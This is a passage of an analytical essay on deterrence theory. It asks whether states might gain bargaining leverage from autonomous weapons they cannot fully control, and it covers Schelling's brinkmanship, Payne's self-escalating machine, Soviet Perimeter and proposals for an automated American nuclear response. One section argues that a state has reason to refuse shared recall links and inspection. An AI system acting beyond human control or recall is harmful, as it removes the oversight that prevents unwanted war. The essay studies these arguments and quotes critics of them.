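# Deliberate unpredictability of autonomous weapons as a source of deterrence

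## The claim and the terms it needs

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Most writers treat the chance that such a weapon will act against its owner's wishes as a hazard to reduce. A less common view, which comes from the theory of nuclear bargaining, is that a state could use this chance to deter an opponent. The opponent may back down from a confrontation because nobody, including the weapon's owner, can promise that the weapon will not attack.

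Suppose two coastal states claim the same reef. One, the owner of the weapons, keeps a dozen uncrewed patrol craft around it, each with missiles and software that can pick out and attack a ship. The other, its rival, is about to send a survey vessel with two naval escorts. The owner never threatens to fire. Its spokesman tells reporters only that the craft run on their own sensors, that radio contact near the reef is poor, and that the navy cannot guarantee how the craft will react to warships. The rival's admirals must now consider that a craft might fire without orders, and that this might start a war that would ruin both states. If they keep their ships at home, the owner has benefited from its weak control over its own weapons.

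The reef example is invented, but its elements are familiar. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, Leys (2018) built crisis scenarios around systems close to ones that armed forces had already fielded or prototyped. In one, an American autonomous aircraft rams a Chinese drone to protect a piloted jet. In another, American submersibles keep hunting Chinese warships after a ceasefire because their commanders have lost the satellites needed to call them off. The governments in these scenarios would much rather have had control of their weapons, whereas the owner of the patrol craft advertises that it may not have control.

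### Deterrence, compellence and credibility

The owner at the reef is attempting deterrence, which means persuading an opponent not to act by making the expected harm from acting too great. If the survey vessel had already anchored and the owner wanted it to leave, the same hint would have been an attempt at compellence, which means using threats to make an opponent change what it is already doing. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, a study of automated nuclear launch systems, note that scholars generally consider compellence harder than deterrence, since a government that reverses course under threat has visibly given in. A government that is deterred from sending ships can claim that it never intended to send them.

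A threat can work by denial ("you will not succeed") or by punishment ("you will suffer for it"). The spokesman's hint relies on punishment, and the harm that should worry the rival is the war a single missile could start. A dozen patrol craft might be able to stop two escorts, but the hint does not depend on that.

Simple arithmetic helps show how likely the hint must make war seem. Let G be what the rival gains if it sails and no war follows, H what it loses if war follows, and p the chance of war if it sails, as the rival sees it. Assume for now that staying at home is perfectly safe. The rival then does better to stay at home whenever p × H is greater than (1 − p) × G. If H is 200 times G, a chance of about one in 200 is enough. The threat's credibility is p, the likelihood the rival assigns to the threatened harm. A credible threat can still fail if the rival cares enough about the reef,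 so Schwartz and Horowitz measure a threat's credibility separately from its effectiveness, meaning the target's willingness to give in.

A state with powerful weapons can easily make H large, but it has trouble raising p. Suppose the owner had simply announced that it would go to war if the escorts sailed, and they sailed anyway. It would then have to choose between losing the reef and starting a war that would destroy it too, and it would presumably let the reef go. The rival can work this out in advance, so it puts p close to zero, and even an enormous H does not deter it. The problem is most acute between nuclear powers that could each absorb a first strike and still retaliate, especially when one threatens war on behalf of an ally. Charles de Gaulle, the French president, doubted that the United States would really give up New York to save Paris. Scholars dispute how badly the problem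 weakens nuclear threats. Schwartz and Horowitz contrast the political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, who found little evidence that nuclear weapons are useful for anything beyond self-defence, with Matthew Kroenig, who holds that they can be effective tools of coercion.

One way out is for the threatener to give up some of its freedom to back down. Leaders can make a threat in public, so that retreat costs them support at home. They can also hand launch authority to junior commanders or put their forces on hair-trigger alert. In each case, barring a mechanical failure, someone still has to decide to fire and may balk. The economist Thomas Schelling described a more radical option, the threat that leaves something to chance, in which the threatener does not fully control whether the threat is carried out. Schwartz and Horowitz apply this reasoning to computers that could launch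 nuclear weapons. They note that most military uses of AI will be non-nuclear, and they leave it to future research whether anything similar holds for those uses. The patrol craft at the reef are one such use.

### Degrees of human control

Whether the spokesman's hint is plausible depends on what the owner's officers can do while the craft are at sea. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) distinguishes three arrangements. With a human in the loop, the machine performs a task and then waits for approval, so the patrol craft reports a ship and does nothing more until an officer agrees to an attack. With a human on the loop, the machine continues unless somebody intervenes, so the craft will fire if the officer watching the screen does nothing. With a human out of the loop, nobody can observe the craft and correct it in time. A weapon with a human on the loop or out of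 the loop is autonomous, while one with a human in the loop is only semi-autonomous.

Autonomous weapons in this sense already exist. United States Navy ships carry the Phalanx, a close-in defence against anti-ship missiles that have got past the ship's other defences. Crews can set it to find and engage incoming missiles automatically because, as Leys explains, waiting even seconds for a sailor's approval could result in the loss of the ship. Sailors supervise the system, so a human is "on the loop". Leys doubts that such supervision will be of much use once engagements happen faster than humans can react.

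The three labels can also make a weapon's level of human control seem fixed. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, has objected to classifying weapons by degree of control. It prefers to ask which tasks the person has and which the computer has, and it recognises that this division may shift during a mission. In good conditions, an officer ashore watches each patrol craft and can order it to hold fire. If jamming or bad weather cuts the link ten minutes later, the human is out of the loop, though the craft and its software are the same. When the spokesman mentions poor radio contact, he is telling the rival that even the owner may not know whether an officer will be supervising the craft when the escorts arrive.

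### Control methods and four ways to share them

According to Scharre, controlling an autonomous system requires the operator to be able both to predict what it will do where it operates, including the conditions under which it will fail, and to take corrective action when it does something else. Loss of control here means that a weapon acts outside its owner's orders and the owner cannot stop it in time. Scharre uses the phrase a little more broadly, for any departure from what the operator intended. The damage depends on the task, the surroundings and how long it takes before somebody can step in. At the extreme, a faulty weapon could keep attacking the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition, and every other weapon of the same type could have the same fault.

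A control method is any technique for keeping a weapon within its orders. To predict how its craft will behave, the navy tests them against fishing boats, decoys and ships with broken transponders, and learns when the software mistakes one for another. Limits on area and time, such as a ten-mile box and a six-hour patrol, reduce the number of unforeseen situations a craft meets and the harm it can do in one. An officer who monitors the craft can see when something is going wrong and send an abort or recall command. Scharre stresses that as systems grow more complex, the possible interactions inside them and with their environment become too numerous to test, so good practice lowers the chance of an accident without removing it.

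"Sharing" such methods can mean several things, of which publication demands the least of states. *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024), a summary from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, presents 22 practices that American, Indian, European and Chinese experts settled on after nearly two years of unofficial talks. One is that states should publicly release aspects of how they test and evaluate military systems that contain AI.

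A state can also transfer a method, meaning a technique or device that a rival can use. The standard precedent is the permissive action link, a coded lock that guards against unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. The United States developed such locks during the Cold War and offered to share them, as CSET's *Great Powers Must Talk to Each Other About AI* recounts. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests failsafe mechanisms and supervisory algorithms as possible modern counterparts. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws on the same precedent and explains that a state may want its competitors to be safer for the sake of its own safety. RAND also warns that help with safety may improve the competitor's AI in other respects, so it considers risk management protocols and incident reporting safer subjects for cooperation than technical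 matters.

Agreement on common standards goes further in one respect, because each party accepts a view of what adequate control requires. The 22 practices could be a starting point for these standards. They include testing failsafe modes, especially in high-risk lethal autonomous weapons, making plans that identify catastrophic errors in advance, and having governments consider which practices might form the basis of a binding instrument. Governments have already made a looser commitment in the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) reports that 60 countries have endorsed the declaration, and proposes an agreement on incidents with autonomous systems, modeled on the Cold War agreement on incidents at sea.

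Finally, states can verify, meaning that each gets some way to check that the other uses the methods it has promised to use. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) examined four areas of technical work on AI safety in general, weighed the risks of cooperating in each, and concluded that developing verification mechanisms and protocols may be well suited to cooperation between rivals. Verification gives a rival evidence of what a state does, which publication alone does not. A navy could publish a good test manual and still send out patrol craft with no recall link, but this would be much harder with foreign inspectors at the dock.

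### The claim in five steps

States are usually expected to want as much control over their weapons as they can get. Horowitz writes that "militaries like to have full control over their weapons systems", particularly those that can cause mass destruction, and that leaders prefer not to limit their own options when a conflict might escalate. If he is right, control methods should be among the easier topics for rivals to discuss.

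The contrary thought appears in Payne, in *AI Arms and Influence*, a short essay that applies Schelling's ideas to AI. Kenneth Payne's first lesson for strategy is that a powerful system not entirely under its owner's control is "one worth respecting", and that an opponent should think twice before escalating against it. He imagines a machine that can raise the intensity of a confrontation by itself, and an owner who switches it on with no means of interceding afterwards. It may escalate or it may not, and the uncertainty ought to give the owner's enemies pause. Payne's essay does not go on to ask how such an owner should respond to an offer of shared control methods. Extending his reasoning to that question gives the following argument:

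1. A rival yields more readily to a danger that its opponent cannot fully control than to a threat that its opponent would have to choose to carry out.
2. Autonomous weapons can supply that danger.
3. What the owner gains in bargaining exceeds what the danger costs it.
4. Accepting shared control methods would destroy the danger, or the appearance of it.
5. The state therefore has a reason to refuse shared control methods.

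In step 1, the war over the reef is equally terrible whether an admiral orders the first shot or a patrol craft fires it without orders. The step concerns only which of these the rival finds easier to believe. The verb in step 2 is loose, because a weapon might supply the danger either by being liable to escape control or by merely seeming so to the other side. The cost in step 3 covers anything an uncontrolled weapon might do to its owner, from attacking its owner's ships to starting a war the owner did not want.

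Step 4 allows for two routes. A working recall link removes the danger itself, whereas a public promise to fit one could remove the rival's belief in the danger before anyone modifies the craft. The conclusion gives the state a reason that other reasons could outweigh. It also applies only to shared methods, so a navy could refuse every common standard and still keep a private recall code.

Suppose the neighbours of the two states propose that every uncrewed vessel near the reef should carry a tested recall link, open to inspection. The owner's navy would ordinarily have little reason to object, since the link is cheap and might save it from a disaster. But on the five-step argument, the government has a reason to decline, because once inspectors have seen the link work, a spokesman who says the navy cannot guarantee how its craft will react will struggle to convince anyone.

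## How a risk that neither side fully controls can deter

The idea that a rival yields more readily to a danger the threatening side cannot fully control comes from Thomas Schelling's work on nuclear bargaining. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) begins with the weakness of vague threats. A government that says it "may" go to war over a provocation admits that it can still choose not to. Its rival can then guess, as the rival at the reef did, that the government would back down. If the rival goes ahead and nothing happens, that guess looks correct.

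A threat that leaves something to chance can deter even when the government making it is obviously reluctant to fight, because a false alarm, a mechanical failure or a panicking officer might start the war anyway. The opponent must then consider how well both sides can avoid an accident.

### The two climbers

Schelling imagines two climbers roped together. One wants a concession from the other. He would gain nothing by threatening to jump, because the fall would kill them both and his partner knows he would not choose that. But he can move closer to the edge, where the ground is loose and he might slip despite his best efforts. This can frighten his partner even if his partner does not think he is suicidal.

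Schelling describes the brink as a curved slope that gets steeper towards the drop, where neither the climber nor an onlooker can be sure how great the risk is at any point. In *Arms and Influence* (1966) he considers the opposite case, in a passage that *We haven't got but one more day* (Dixit, McAdams and Skeath, 2019) quotes at length. If the edge were clearly marked and the footing firm, neither climber could endanger the other by walking up to it. Brinkmanship, which means deliberately raising a shared risk of disaster so that the other side yields first, therefore needs a real chance of falling. Schelling makes the same point with a rowing boat. A passenger who threatens to tip the boat over unless his companion rows is unconvincing, but he makes more of an impression if he starts rocking it.

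Such a threat can work without anyone planning it. Schelling suggested that Soviet leaders might notice American forces going on alert whenever the Soviets caused trouble, and might worry that forces on alert are more prone to accidents. The alert would frighten them even though it had a sound defensive purpose. Similarly, a navy that lets its patrol craft fire without approval, only because it needs fast reactions, might find that its rival has become more cautious.

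A threat of this kind also stays credible after an opponent defies it. A government that promises war and then does nothing has shown that it was bluffing, but if it warned only of a one-in-ten chance of war, peace was the likely outcome anyway. Schelling compares the opponent to someone who has survived one round of Russian roulette and has little reason to think the game safe. The argument is weaker when nobody knows the odds to begin with, as with new software. If every visit to the reef really carried a 10 per cent risk, ten visits in a row would pass quietly only about 35 per cent of the time, so a rival that had made ten quiet visits could reasonably start to think the risk was lower.

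### When the target yields

How large must the risk be? The comparison from the reef example can be turned into a general threshold. Let V be what the target gains from safe defiance, D what it loses in a disaster, and r the risk if defied, meaning the chance of disaster if the target crosses the line. With yielding counted as zero and again assumed to be perfectly safe, defiance is worth (1 − r)V − rD on average, and the target does better to yield when

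rD > (1 − r)V, which is the same as r > V/(V + D).

With illustrative values of V = 10 and D = 100, the threshold is 10/110, or about 9.1 per cent. Schelling derives the same rule in different notation. He sets the target's gain at 1 and its loss at X, and finds that the risk must exceed 1/(1 + X).

A risk of accident can raise r above zero even if the owner does not seem willing to destroy itself. The worse the disaster, the smaller the risk needed to deter the target. With D at 1,000 instead of 100, the threshold falls to about 1 per cent. It rises to a third if D stays at 100 but the target values the prize five times as much.

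### What the threat is worth to its owner

A larger risk is more frightening, but Schelling's reason for restraint is that threats sometimes fail, and the owner then has to live through whatever risk it created. The owner may have misjudged what the target wants, or its message may not have got through. The target may also be unable to stop allies or commanders who have already set off.

Suppose the owner has the same stakes as the target. The owner gains 10 if the target yields, loses 100 in a disaster, and gets nothing if the target defies it and no disaster follows. Let q be the chance that the target yields. The threat is worth 10q − (1 − q) × r × 100 on average. When r is 10 per cent, this becomes 10q − 10(1 − q), which is positive only if q is above 50 per cent. The table repeats the calculation for other levels of risk, with the same illustrative stakes.

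| Risk if defied | Average value of defiance to the target | Chance of yielding above which the threat pays the owner |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | +4.5 | 33% |
| 10% | −1 | 50% |
| 20% | −12 | 67% |
| 50% | −45 | 83% |
| 100% | −100 | 91% |

The best threat in this model is the smallest one that works. At a 5 per cent risk of disaster, the target does better to defy. At 10 per cent it does better to yield, and any higher risk only adds danger for the owner. If the owner believes the target is 80 per cent likely to yield, threatening a 10 per cent risk is worth 6 to the owner on average, while threatening certain disaster is worth −12.

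Schelling points out that this conclusion assumes the chance that deterrence fails is the same however large the risk. He compares it to a world with two kinds of burglar, those who steal for money and can be deterred, and those who steal for fun and cannot. If burglars instead vary in how easily they are deterred, a larger risk will deter more of them, and the owner has some reason to go above the minimum. Governments probably vary in the same way, so the 9.1 per cent threshold is better treated as a minimum than as a recommended setting.

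Dixit and colleagues call brinkmanship "a deliberate and controlled loss of control". The owner gives up control over whether the disaster happens but must keep control over how likely it is. Schelling's ideal device for this was a box containing a roulette wheel that would spin once a day and start a war if the wrong number came up, with odds known to both sides. An autonomous weapon is a poor substitute because the chance that, for example, a patrol craft fires on an escort depends on the sea, the software and how the escort behaves. An owner that aims for a 10 per cent risk and unknowingly creates a 40 per cent one needs a target that is more than 80 per cent likely to yield. To find out which risk it has created, the owner would have to test the craft thoroughly, much as it would if it only wanted to make the craft safe.

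### Shared danger and resolve

The owner needs to rely on chance only because the disaster would hurt the owner too. If it could ruin its rival without harming itself, it could threaten to do so on purpose and the rival would believe it. At the reef, the shared disaster is the war. A missile that sinks an escort hurts mainly the rival, and if no war followed, the owner might be quite willing to threaten such a strike openly.

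Sharing the danger also gives the target a reason to hold out. The climber on the slope is frightened too, and his partner may wait to see whether he scrambles back up. Schelling accepts that a risky move may lead only to a "war of nerves" if its maker can reverse it. The outcome then depends on resolve, or how much risk each side will bear for what is at stake. Suppose two states would each lose 100 in a war, but the first values the reef at 30 and the second at 10. By the formula, the first can tolerate a risk of up to about 23 per cent, and the second up to 9.1 per cent. If the risk starts low and climbs, the second state yields first, even if it has the stronger navy.

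In practice neither government knows the other's limit. Dixit and colleagues modelled this situation and applied the model to the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the United States blockaded Cuba to make the Soviet Union remove its nuclear missiles. On each of thirteen days, each side either concedes or holds out. If both hold out, the probability of disaster is 1 per cent on the first day, rising to 75 per cent on the twelfth and 100 per cent on the last. A side gains 1 by winning and loses 1 by conceding. Each side privately knows how much it would lose in a disaster, which can be anything from 0 to 10. The 10 per cent of possible leaders who would lose less from disaster than from conceding never give in.

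In the solution, the leaders who most fear disaster concede early, so the opponents who remain each day are tougher and face a greater risk. By the twelfth day, Saturday 27 October, the chance of disaster that day is about 46 per cent, even allowing for the possibility that somebody concedes. Dixit and colleagues stress that their inputs are guesses, so the exact figure deserves little weight. The pattern is more informative, because it shows that a government learns that its opponent is resolute only by holding out and running the risk.

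People inside the same government disagreed about the risk too. Dixit and colleagues report that President Kennedy put the chance of war at 20 per cent on the day the blockade began. Daniel Ellsberg, then a junior official in one of the working groups, and his immediate superiors put it between 0.1 and 1 per cent. A leader with the illustrative threshold of 9.1 per cent would yield on Kennedy's estimate but hold out on Ellsberg's. Ellsberg later decided that the higher figures had been right, because he had not known at the time how far the leaders were losing control.

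### Leaders who still have to choose

In the abstract of *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (2023), the political scientists Reid Pauly and Rose McDermott ask how chance can give a state leverage while leaders "still retain agency over the 'choice' to escalate". Unlike a climber who has slipped, a president whose ship has been hit can still decide what happens next. If a rational leader would never choose mutual destruction before the incident, it is hard to see why he would choose it afterwards. Pauly and McDermott look to psychology for the element of chance, because leaders differ in their tolerance for risk and their self-control under strain, and none can be sure how another will react.

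The Cuban crisis gives some support to both sides of this argument. On the same Saturday, the officers of a Soviet submarine near the blockade line considered firing a nuclear torpedo. As Dixit and colleagues tell it, the rules required three officers to agree, and only two did. The outcome was a matter of chance for Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, who had no control over it, but it was also the choice of the officer who decided against firing.

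A contributor to a policy roundtable published by RJISSF, a forum for scholarship on international security, observes that Schelling's strategy assumes a strong possibility of inadvertent war. The historian Marc Trachtenberg disputed that assumption in his work on the outbreak of war in 1914. If great wars almost never start by accident, the risk that Schelling's strategy relies on is close to zero and would do little to deter an adversary.

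This objection is a serious one for the patrol craft. War over the reef would require a craft to fire without orders and two governments to turn the incident into a war. Suppose the craft has a 30 per cent chance of firing and one such incident in ten leads to war. Defying it then carries a 3 per cent risk of war, well short of the 9.1 per cent threshold. To reach that threshold with the same odds of escalation, the craft would have to fire about nine times in ten, and the owner would have a weapon that almost always attacks. The prospect of losing a ship and its crew might be enough to keep the rival at home, but the shared risk of war would then add very little to deterrence.

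### Payne's Universal Schelling Machine

A first shot would lead more directly to war if machines also controlled what came next. Payne imagines a machine that escalates on its own, which he calls a "Universal Schelling Machine". He thinks states could be driven to build one because, if both sides' forces can act faster than a human can decide, each side has an incentive to automate. Schwartz and Horowitz explain that an automated threat might succeed where a leader's threat fails, because a computer will not hold back from a ruinous launch unless somebody has programmed it to.

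Payne's machine is designed to get its owner's way, not to be reckless, and it might also be instructed not to devastate the planet. Payne expects the two goals to be hard to reconcile, because somebody would have to decide in advance how much escalation is too much. The machine calculates the odds differently from a person, but people will tend to misread it by imagining a human mind inside it. Even its owner may not understand how it reaches a particular decision. An enemy that considers provoking it therefore faces Schelling's slope with little hope that a frightened president will intervene.

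Payne first discusses a concept car from Jaguar Land Rover with cartoon eyes that turn towards pedestrians. The car is built to stop for anyone. If people were sure of that, Payne argues, they would walk out in front of it, so the eyes are there to make them doubt it. The example helps explain why a state might hesitate to make its weapons visibly safe, since a pedestrian who knows that the car will always give way has the upper hand.

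Payne adds that the fear his machine creates is useful only if the enemy has not switched on a machine of its own. Fear works on people who can still decide to back down, and there may be none once the rival has handed that decision to a computer. In the owner's calculation, q could then drop to zero. With the illustrative stakes and a 10 per cent risk, the owner would lose 10 on average and gain nothing. Payne likens the two machines to drivers racing towards each other after both have thrown away their steering wheels.

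Payne claims only that it is unclear when either of two such machines would accept defeat, not that they would inevitably fight to total destruction. A state could in principle program its system to withdraw whenever the risk exceeded V/(V + D), and the system would then yield without fear. But it would need a reasonable estimate of r, and the other side's machine would be as opaque to it as to everyone else. The deterrent effect is most plausible before either side has switched on its system, while the uncertainty can still deter both governments. Payne thinks this uncertainty could be stabilising for a time, though he ends by suggesting that it may be better not to take part.

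### When backing down costs less face

Even if an uncontrolled machine frightens a rival, it may change what the rival's retreat means. *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare* (Johnson, 2023) suggests that a danger the leaders don't control might be less of a test of resolve between them. Backing down would then do less damage to a government's reputation and status. A government that withdrew its escorts could tell its public that it had kept its sailors away from faulty robots, which sounds better than giving in to a foreign admiral.

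Johnson offers this as a counterpoint, but it can help the owner as well as hurt it. If F is the loss of face from yielding, the target's threshold becomes (V + F)/(V + D). When F is 10, as bad as losing the reef, the target holds out until the risk reaches about 18 per cent. Without the humiliation, it yields at 9.1 per cent. By this calculation, an impersonal danger is more effective than a personal one, at least at keeping the escorts at home.

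But the owner can also retreat more easily, because it can bring its craft home for "software maintenance" without admitting that it lost its nerve. A rival that expects this has more reason to wait. The owner also gains less from winning. If the rival withdrew because the machines were dangerous, nobody learns that the owner was resolute, so the victory will do little to help it in the next dispute.

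Johnson concludes that, for nuclear-armed states in a war that involves AI, the risks of using chance in this way rule out any likely bargaining benefit. He acknowledges that arguments in this field, including his own, are mostly deductive, because there is little evidence on nuclear escalation. He worries more specifically about how leaders judge accidents, because they tend to overestimate their own control over events and to see an adversary as more centralised and disciplined than it is. McDermott (2026) similarly argues that common biases among leaders undermine the assumption of rationality behind much thinking about nuclear stability, and that weapons using AI increase the danger of misperception.

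These biases matter because the target acts on the risk it perceives. An admiral who assumes that the other navy has firm control of its craft may put the chance of an unordered attack at 2 per cent when it is 20 per cent, and send his escorts. If a craft then fires, the same assumption will lead him to conclude that somebody ordered it to.

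## Automatic responses and weapons that cannot be recalled

A state can also try to remove chance from its threat entirely. The owner at the reef could announce that its patrol craft will attack any warship within five miles and that no officer will be able to stop them. This would be an automatic response, meaning one fixed in advance that follows a stated trigger without a fresh human decision. The spokesman would then have to convince the rival that the craft are completely dependable, after earlier hinting to reporters that they might misbehave.

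### The driver without a steering wheel

The standard illustration is the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other down a narrow road. The table uses the same illustrative stakes as before. If only one driver swerves, that driver gets nothing and the other wins a prize worth 10. If both swerve, they share the prize, and if neither does, they crash and each loses 100. The first number in each cell is the first driver's payoff.

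| | Second driver swerves | Second driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| First driver swerves | 5, 5 | 0, 10 |
| First driver goes straight | 10, 0 | −100, −100 |

Each driver should do the opposite of what he expects the other to do. The game therefore has two stable outcomes in which one driver swerves and the other wins, but the payoffs do not determine who wins. In a third stable outcome, both drivers choose at random, each going straight one time in 21. Neither can then gain by changing his odds, and they crash about once in every 440 games.

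The first driver can improve his position by throwing his steering wheel out of the window. He can now only go straight, so the top row of the table no longer applies. The second driver has to choose between 0 for swerving and −100 for a crash, so he swerves, and the first driver wins because he gave up the option to swerve. Schwartz and Horowitz compare automating a nuclear launch to this move.

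In a game of chicken, throwing out the steering wheel works only if the other driver sees it happen while he still has time to turn. He also needs a steering wheel of his own, but Payne compared two rival machines to drivers without one.

A driver who preferred to leave something to chance would keep his steering wheel but let the other driver see that it was loose. With these payoffs, the other driver does better to swerve if he thinks the first car has more than about a 5 per cent chance of going straight. A loose wheel can therefore be enough to make him swerve, but the first driver may crash even after deciding to give way.

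### The black box and the doomsday machine

A weapon needs some way to detect that the rival has crossed the line, which the drivers do not need because their cars collide only if neither turns. If the owner of Schelling's box replaces the roulette wheel with a sensor, the box becomes an automatic response.

Johnson borrows Schelling's term "little black box" for a launch device of this kind. Its response depends on what the adversary does, and the owner would presumably explain this to the adversary beforehand, which leaves less room for misunderstanding. Johnson quotes Schelling's remark that the more automatic the device is, the less reason an enemy has to "test my intentions in a war of nerves". If the owner no longer has a decision to make, the enemy cannot wear down the owner's resolve by holding out.

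The doomsday machine in Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* is an extreme version of this idea. *Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019) recounts that the Soviet device would go off by itself if anyone attacked the Soviet Union with nuclear weapons. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) quotes Strangelove's explanation that the machine is convincing because its "automated and irrevocable" process "rules out human meddling". The machine works as its builders intended, but it fails as a deterrent because the Soviets have not yet told the Americans about it.

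An automatic response thus needs a machine that reliably follows its trigger, while the chance threat needs one that might not. The automatic machine can miss a real violation or react to a false one, and the false alarm is much worse. A machine that missed half of all violations would still leave the rival facing a risk far above its 9.1 per cent threshold. A false alarm ruins both states even though the rival has complied. If the chance of a false alarm is 1 per cent a year, a machine left running for ten years has nearly a 10 per cent chance of starting the war its owner wanted to prevent.

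The owner of such a box would therefore welcome better sensors and more testing, and might even want its rival to watch the tests. But it has reason to avoid an abort command, because a rival that knows about the command will expect the owner to use it.

The owner can give up control before the trigger, after it, or both. The owner has control before the trigger if it can switch the device off and the device will not attack without cause, and control after the trigger if somebody can still stop the response. The film's machine allows neither, because trying to disarm it also sets it off. If patrol craft fire automatically at warships within five miles, but the navy can switch them off when no warship is that close, the navy gives up only the control after the trigger. In the original hint, the craft might fire without orders and might then be out of radio contact, so the owner's control is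 doubtful both before and after the trigger.

### Perimeter

The Soviet Union built a less extreme system, Perimeter, which Western writers often call Dead Hand. *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* (Ryabikhin, 2019) reports that the Russian defence ministry dates Perimeter's introduction to 1986. Officials have disclosed very little about how it works, so outside accounts rely on interviews and unconfirmed reports and differ on important details.

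Somebody first had to turn Perimeter on. Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, write that this was meant for the exceptional case in which Soviet leaders feared they could lose command of their nuclear forces. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, the system then monitored a network of radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors for evidence of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If the sensors detected one, the system checked for a working communications link to the leadership. If the link worked, the leaders could presumably give their own orders. If it did not, the system treated them as dead and passed launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker.

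In Field's account, the bunker held three officers, who would launch small command rockets. These would fly across the country and trigger the launch of all the remaining missiles. Ryabikhin adds that the signal would go to missiles on submarines as well as on land.

The people in the bunker could still refuse to launch. In *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine*, Thompson (2009) asked Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet colonel who knew the system, what he would do if he were alone there. Yarynich replied, "I cannot say if I would push the button." An officer there would probably launch, because he would have a checklist in front of him and every sign that the enemy had just killed everyone he knew. Smith (2009), in *The Dead Hand*, raised the possibility that Perimeter could have launched without any human involvement. Most descriptions of the system include at least one person, but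 the public evidence cannot settle whether one was required.

Perimeter was meant to ensure Soviet retaliation even if an American strike killed the country's leaders, so Schwartz and Horowitz call it "a fundamentally defensive system". Smith also reports Thompson's argument that the designers wanted to keep an overeager Soviet leader from launching too early in a crisis. A leader who received an ambiguous warning could turn Perimeter on and wait, because retaliation would follow even if the warning proved true and he died. Used this way, the system reduces the risk of accidental war, which brinkmanship deliberately raises.

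Soviet leaders therefore kept much of the control over Perimeter until it was triggered. They chose when to turn it on, and a false sensor reading could not by itself bypass them while their communications worked. Once it was triggered, control passed to an officer they had put in place. Perimeter is a poor precedent for a weapon that might escape its owner's control, because its designers were trying to preserve a decision that the enemy might otherwise have prevented.

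### The case for an American dead hand

Lowther and McGiffin, two American deterrence specialists, proposed in 2019 that the United States consider a system of its own. They were concerned that a president would have too little time to respond to an attack. Soviet bombers in the 1950s would have taken hours to reach the United States, but a land-based missile takes about 30 minutes and a submarine-launched one about 15. A hypersonic cruise missile might leave only six minutes. An adversary that believed it could strike before the president could give an order might be tempted to try.

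Lowther and McGiffin found serious drawbacks in three other remedies. The United States could build forces that could survive a first strike and retaliate, adopt a policy of attacking first when intelligence showed that an attack was imminent, or place missiles close to its adversaries so that they faced the same time pressure and agreed to negotiate. The fourth option was a system in which the president chooses responses in advance and artificial intelligence detects an attack, matches it to one of those responses and directs the forces. Unlike Perimeter, the system would act on its own assessment of incoming weapons, so it would not have to wait for an explosion.

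They were more cautious than their title suggests. They acknowledged that AI has often failed and that a system cannot learn nuclear war by playing it repeatedly, the way a computer learns the board game Go. They wrote that their main concern was the shrinking time for decisions, whichever remedy the country chose.

In *Whither Skynet?* (2019), the historian and weapons analyst Luke O'Brien disputed both the problem and the remedy. He argued that Russia's new Avangard glide vehicle is slower than an ordinary intercontinental missile on a long flight, so it gives a president more warning. Russia's nuclear-powered torpedo cannot reach a command centre in Nebraska, and submarines have been able to fire cruise missiles at Washington for decades. Even a successful surprise attack would leave American missile submarines at sea.

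O'Brien's second argument is that the data would be unreliable. Before a war, an adversary has every reason to flood American sensors with false information, and once fighting starts it may destroy the sensors and the networks that connect them. A Go player always knows where the pieces are, but a launch system would have to act on information that was partly false and partly missing. O'Brien doubts that a system tolerant enough to ignore these problems would do any better than the people it replaced. He prefers mobile command posts, redundant communications and written orders for submarine captains to open if the government is gone. He thinks people should make the launch decision, with AI assisting them.

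Field reports further doubts from Michael Horowitz, who later studied automated nuclear threats with Schwartz. Countries have never attacked each other with nuclear missiles, so Horowitz says engineers would have to train the warning software entirely on simulated data. People might also trust the software too much. In one study, pilots said they would not believe an automated engine-fire warning without other evidence, but in a simulator they believed it anyway and afterwards remembered evidence that had not existed. Horowitz contrasts the pilots with Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged a warning of five incoming missiles to be false. Horowitz also thinks secure retaliatory forces make a fast response less necessary. Lowther and McGiffin answer that a country launching a second strike has already been hit by the first.

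About five years later, Lowther and McGiffin described a more detailed design in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published in War on the Rocks. In manual mode, the system would speed up warning and remind the president of the response he had chosen in peacetime. In automatic mode, it would carry out that response. During a crisis, the president could switch from manual to automatic and notify the adversary of the change. Several algorithms of different design would assess the same data, and a person would have to step in if their assessments differed.

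Requiring the algorithms to agree lowers the chance of a false alarm, but if O'Brien is right about damaged sensors, they are most likely to disagree during a real attack. The decision would then fall to people who might be dead or out of contact. In automatic mode, the president gives up control after the trigger, but before it he could presumably switch back. That makes his commitment weaker than an irreversible one, and an adversary might hold out in the hope that he will reverse it.

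Neither Lowther and McGiffin nor their critics regard an unreliable system as an advantage. Lowther and McGiffin's proposal depends on an adversary being certain of retaliation, and every malfunction the critics describe counts against the proposal.

### Unmanned vehicles that cannot be called back

Conventional weapons can also work automatically, and some proposals go further than Perimeter did. Straub (2016), in *Consideration of the use of autonomous, non-recallable unmanned vehicles and programs*, considers using unmanned craft and software that their owner cannot stop or recall after release as a deterrent or a threat. He compares them with mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers deter each other because each could destroy the other even after being attacked. He also compares them with the *Zanryū Nipponhei*, Japanese soldiers who kept fighting long after the Second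 World War ended.

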